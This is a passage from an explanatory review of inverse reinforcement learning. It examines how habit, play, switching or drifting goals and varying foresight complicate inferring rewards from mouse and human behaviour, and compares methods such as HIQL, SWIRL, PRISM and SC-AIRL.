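Neal and colleagues describe habits differently, as responses triggered by a place or a preceding action and strengthened by repetition. If they are right, the drive may not even be evidence of past rewards. It would show how often he had gone to the office, but not whether he loved the job or merely kept it. An observer that correctly identified the drive as a habit would still need to know which account applies before it could infer anything about his wishes.

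The model of the simulated taxi driver allowed for routines, but that doesn't solve this problem, because the driver still chose routines for the reward they would bring. A fact from outside the recording would help, such as the date on which the person being recorded changed jobs. An observer who knew that date would know that the old destination had lost its value, as the food did in Adams's experiment once it had been paired with illness.

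No published study appears to have tested reward inference on people whom a devaluation test had shown to be acting from habit, so the size of the error in real people is unknown.

### Children who take on needless costs

People are inefficient out of habit without choosing to be, but in play they choose to be inefficient. Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz (2023) studied this in four- and five-year-olds in *Not Playing by the Rules*. The children fetched and searched for things efficiently when they had a practical reason to, but put in effort they could have avoided when the same kind of task was a game.

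Suppose that a child can reach a toy in 4 steps or by a winding path of 10, that each step has a reward of −1, and that she takes each route half the time. Under Ziebart and colleagues' path-based model, equally frequent routes must have equal total rewards, so the observer infers a hidden bonus of 6 for the winding path. The bonus is a fair description of her play, but it no longer applies a minute later, when her father asks her to bring him the toy. A robot that learned the bonus could still take the winding path when asked to deliver something.

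Calling the long route noise is no better, because a child at play may take the long way every time.

Chu and Schulz also tested children as observers. When the children saw someone act inefficiently, they inferred that the person was playing. They had evidently expected efficient behaviour and took its absence as a sign that the person had a different goal. An observer without that expectation would have missed the sign, which suggests keeping the efficiency assumption and allowing the goal to change.

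### A reward for each group of recordings

Several kinds of IRL do allow for more than one goal. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) describe the simplest in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*. This method sorts whole recordings into clusters. The program first guesses which recordings share a goal. It then fits one reward function to each cluster, moves each recording to the cluster whose reward function explains it best, and repeats these two steps. With a month of kitchen footage, it might separate the mornings when the woman makes tea from those when she packs a lunch.

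Each recording still has only one goal. If she makes tea and reads a message in the same morning, that recording has to go into the tea cluster, the message cluster, or a third cluster whose goal combines the two.

### Rewards that drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change during a recording. They start from a few goal maps, each of which gives every place a fixed reward. The reward for being in place s at time t is

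r(s, t) = Σ αₖ(t) · uₖ(s), summed over the goal maps k.

Here uₖ(s) is the reward that map k assigns to place s, and αₖ(t) is the map's weight at time t. In the model, each weight is likely to change only a little from one step to the next, as thirst or tiredness might.

They applied it to mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Ten mice were short of water and could drink at one end point. Another ten had unlimited water outside the labyrinth and none inside it. All of them could come and go for seven hours. The researchers selected 200 and 207 similar trips from the two groups. As a side effect, this left out roughly the first 25 trips by each mouse, when it was still learning the layout.

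Two reward maps were enough for each group. The thirsty mice had a "water" map, which had the most weight at the start of a trip, and a "home" map, which had the most weight after about six seconds. The other mice had a "home" map and a map that Ashwood and colleagues call "explore", which rewarded much of the labyrinth but not its entrance. On trips not used in the fitting, the model predicted the mice's moves much better than IRL with one fixed reward, although the comparison is shown in a graph without exact numbers.

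The smooth drift is hard to interpret because all the trips in a group share weights. If each mouse lost interest in water abruptly but at a different time, the proportion of mice still heading for water would fall gradually, and so would the shared weight.

### Rewards that switch

Zhu and colleagues assume that an animal's goals change abruptly. Their method, HIQL, assumes the animal has a hidden intention at each step. Each intention has its own reward function, and the chance of switching to another intention depends only on the current one. HIQL alternates between estimating which intention was active at each step and fitting each intention's reward function to the steps assigned to it.

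For the thirsty mice, two intentions, which Zhu and colleagues call "thirsty" and "tired", gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. The method predicted the mice's moves better than the drifting model did. Averaged over 200 trips, the estimated probability of being "thirsty" fell gradually, even though the model allows only sudden switches, so abrupt changes in each animal can produce a smooth average.

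Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function describes changes of intention better than a smooth one. But their model and the drifting model they compare it with also fit rewards by different procedures. In a simulated grid, this difference let their model beat the drifting model even when both had only one reward, and it may explain some of their model's lead with the mice. Better evidence for their conclusion is that adding intentions helped their model a lot and the drifting model very little.

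A mouse that has just drunk is more likely to want something else. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIRL, a method in which the chance of switching goals depends on where the animal is, and the reward can also depend on where it has just been. This matters in the labyrinth because the mice could drink only once every 90 seconds. In the "explore" mode, the model assigned a reward of 1.0 for leaving the drinking place and 0.4 for staying there.

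Ke and colleagues used 238 recordings of 500 moves each from the ten thirsty mice, whereas earlier work had used selected trips of about 20 steps. They report three modes, which they call "water", "home" and "explore". Visits to the drinking place usually came near the end of a "water" stretch, although the program was not given the water's location.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM; Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the fixed rules for switching with a small neural network that retains information from earlier in the recording. In the paper's test, PRISM scored higher than SWIRL on the same 238 recordings.

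| Method | Recordings of thirsty mice | Goals reported | Prediction compared with one fixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting rewards (Ashwood and colleagues) | 200 selected trips | 2 | Better, shown only as a graph |
| Switching rewards (Zhu and colleagues) | 200 selected trips | 2 | Better, shown only as a graph |
| Switching that depends on place (Ke and colleagues) | 238 long recordings | 3 | Better, shown only as a graph |
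| Switching with a memory network (Sheng and colleagues) | 238 long recordings | 3 | Log-likelihood of −0.65 instead of −0.87 |

If the last row gives the average natural logarithm per move, the typical probability of the move the mouse made rose from 42% to 52%.

That gain is probably inflated. In PRISM, the network that decides which reward applies at each step receives the action taken at that step as an input. If a mouse always turns left under one reward function and always turns right under another, a network that is given the turn can pick the matching reward every time and score perfectly without predicting anything. If the published score uses the network's output directly, as the formulas imply, it partly measures how well the model can describe a move after the fact. Ke and colleagues' score avoids this because their model estimates the mode from earlier moves.

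### Foresight that varies with the situation

A person may seem to change goals when only their planning has changed. Most IRL methods assume that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, kept one reward function but let the number of steps people look ahead depend on the situation.

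Their method, SC-AIRL, trains several policies on the same reward. Each policy adds up the reward explicitly over its own number of steps, or horizon, and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. For one task the horizons were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. Another network then learns how much weight to give each policy in each state. The recordings came from 52 people steering a figure across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway.

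| Model | Actions predicted, crossing the road | Actions predicted, overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed short horizon | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Horizon fixed within each attempt | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Horizon varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

On the crossing task, a single short horizon accounted for most of the improvement over standard IRL. On the highway, letting the horizon vary from moment to moment contributed more. Cloning, which infers no goal, predicted best on both tasks. A simple rule based on the time left before a collision matched cloning's 79.4% on the highway.

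The reward hardly changed. The rewards from SC-AIRL and standard IRL correlated at about 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 for two runs of the same method with different random starting points. Most of the gain in prediction therefore came from a better account of how people plan.

The inferred reward also differed from the behaviour in a sensible way. It was higher for moving forward than for standing still in all ten kinds of situation that Kim and colleagues compared, although pedestrians stood still more often in six of them because they were waiting for cars to pass. An observer that only counted actions would have wrongly inferred that pedestrians preferred standing still in those six.

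Kim and colleagues compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire answers. More anxious people had a less variable horizon (a correlation of −0.30), but the link was weaker and uncertain after allowing for how well they had scored. On the highway, more impulsive people changed their horizon more when a car was close (a correlation of 0.42). Estimates of this change from separate training runs agreed poorly, so it is an unreliable measure of any one driver. Neither task separates short foresight from habit, because a driver who brakes near another car out of habit would look like someone planning a few seconds ahead.

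### Whether the inferred goals are real

A model with more reward functions can describe more kinds of behaviour, so it should fit somewhat better whatever the animal wants. Testing it on new recordings guards against memorising the old ones, but doesn't show that the parts of the model correspond to anything in the animal.

Simulations show that a model can predict behavior well without recovering the correct rewards. Ke and colleagues built an artificial animal with two known goals. All four versions of their model predicted its moves better than IRL with one reward, but only the full version recovered the rewards accurately. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that gives up on its destination after running into enough barriers. Their two-reward model predicted the agent's behavior best and recovered the reward for giving up more accurately than a single-reward model did (an error of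 5.60 against 6.74), but it was less accurate on the reward that drew the agent to its destination (2.40 against 2.06).

The number of goals is partly the researchers' choice. In Ke and colleagues' tests, a fourth mode improved the predictions a little but split "explore" into two similar maps, so they kept three for simplicity. Sheng and colleagues' score kept rising up to six goals, the most they tried. When they applied the method to recordings of people operating a robot arm, they chose four intentions: approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. With five or more, the fit still improved, but the stretches became too short to name.

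The list includes idling, which the method has to give a reward function like any other intention. From the tea recording, it could produce one reward for tea, another for the phone and a third for standing at the window. It would fit these rewards just as well if the person were acting out of habit.

A hidden "intention" also doesn't have to be a goal. Zhu and colleagues also studied nine thirsty mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water at a time. They settled on three intentions, partly because these made biological sense. In "exploitation", the mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't. In "disengaged", they chose at random after getting no water. In "exploration", they switched spouts whether or not they had just got water. The mice presumably wanted water throughout, so the three reward functions seem to describe three ways of looking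 for it.

Letting rewards change also adds to the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the ambiguity can then arise at every time step. A model with a new reward function for each moment could explain any recording, since each action could be its own goal. Researchers have to assume some limit on how rewards change, for instance by preferring as few switches as possible, so the goals they find depend on that assumption as well as on the animal.

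Evidence from outside the behaviour would be more convincing, and two groups have looked for it in the brain. Both used recordings of mice wandering in an empty arena, with simultaneous measurements of dopamine, a chemical messenger that carries signals related to reward. Ke and colleagues found five modes, whose inferred rewards had correlations of 0.04, 0.18, 0.27, 0.40 and 0.48 with dopamine. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of around 0.3. The inferred rewards are therefore not arbitrary, but even the highest correlation, 0.48, accounts for only 23% of the variation, and the reward for one of the five modes is almost unrelated to dopamine.

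The labyrinth offers a rough version of the devaluation test. The thirsty mice had a "water" goal, while for the others the same end point was worth no more than the average place, as we would expect if the goals were real. But the second group had no water in the labyrinth at all, and any summary of where the mice went would also have differed between the groups. A better test would leave the water in place and let trained mice drink their fill before they went in. A mouse that still ran straight to the water would be acting from habit, but each of these methods would record a strong desire for water.
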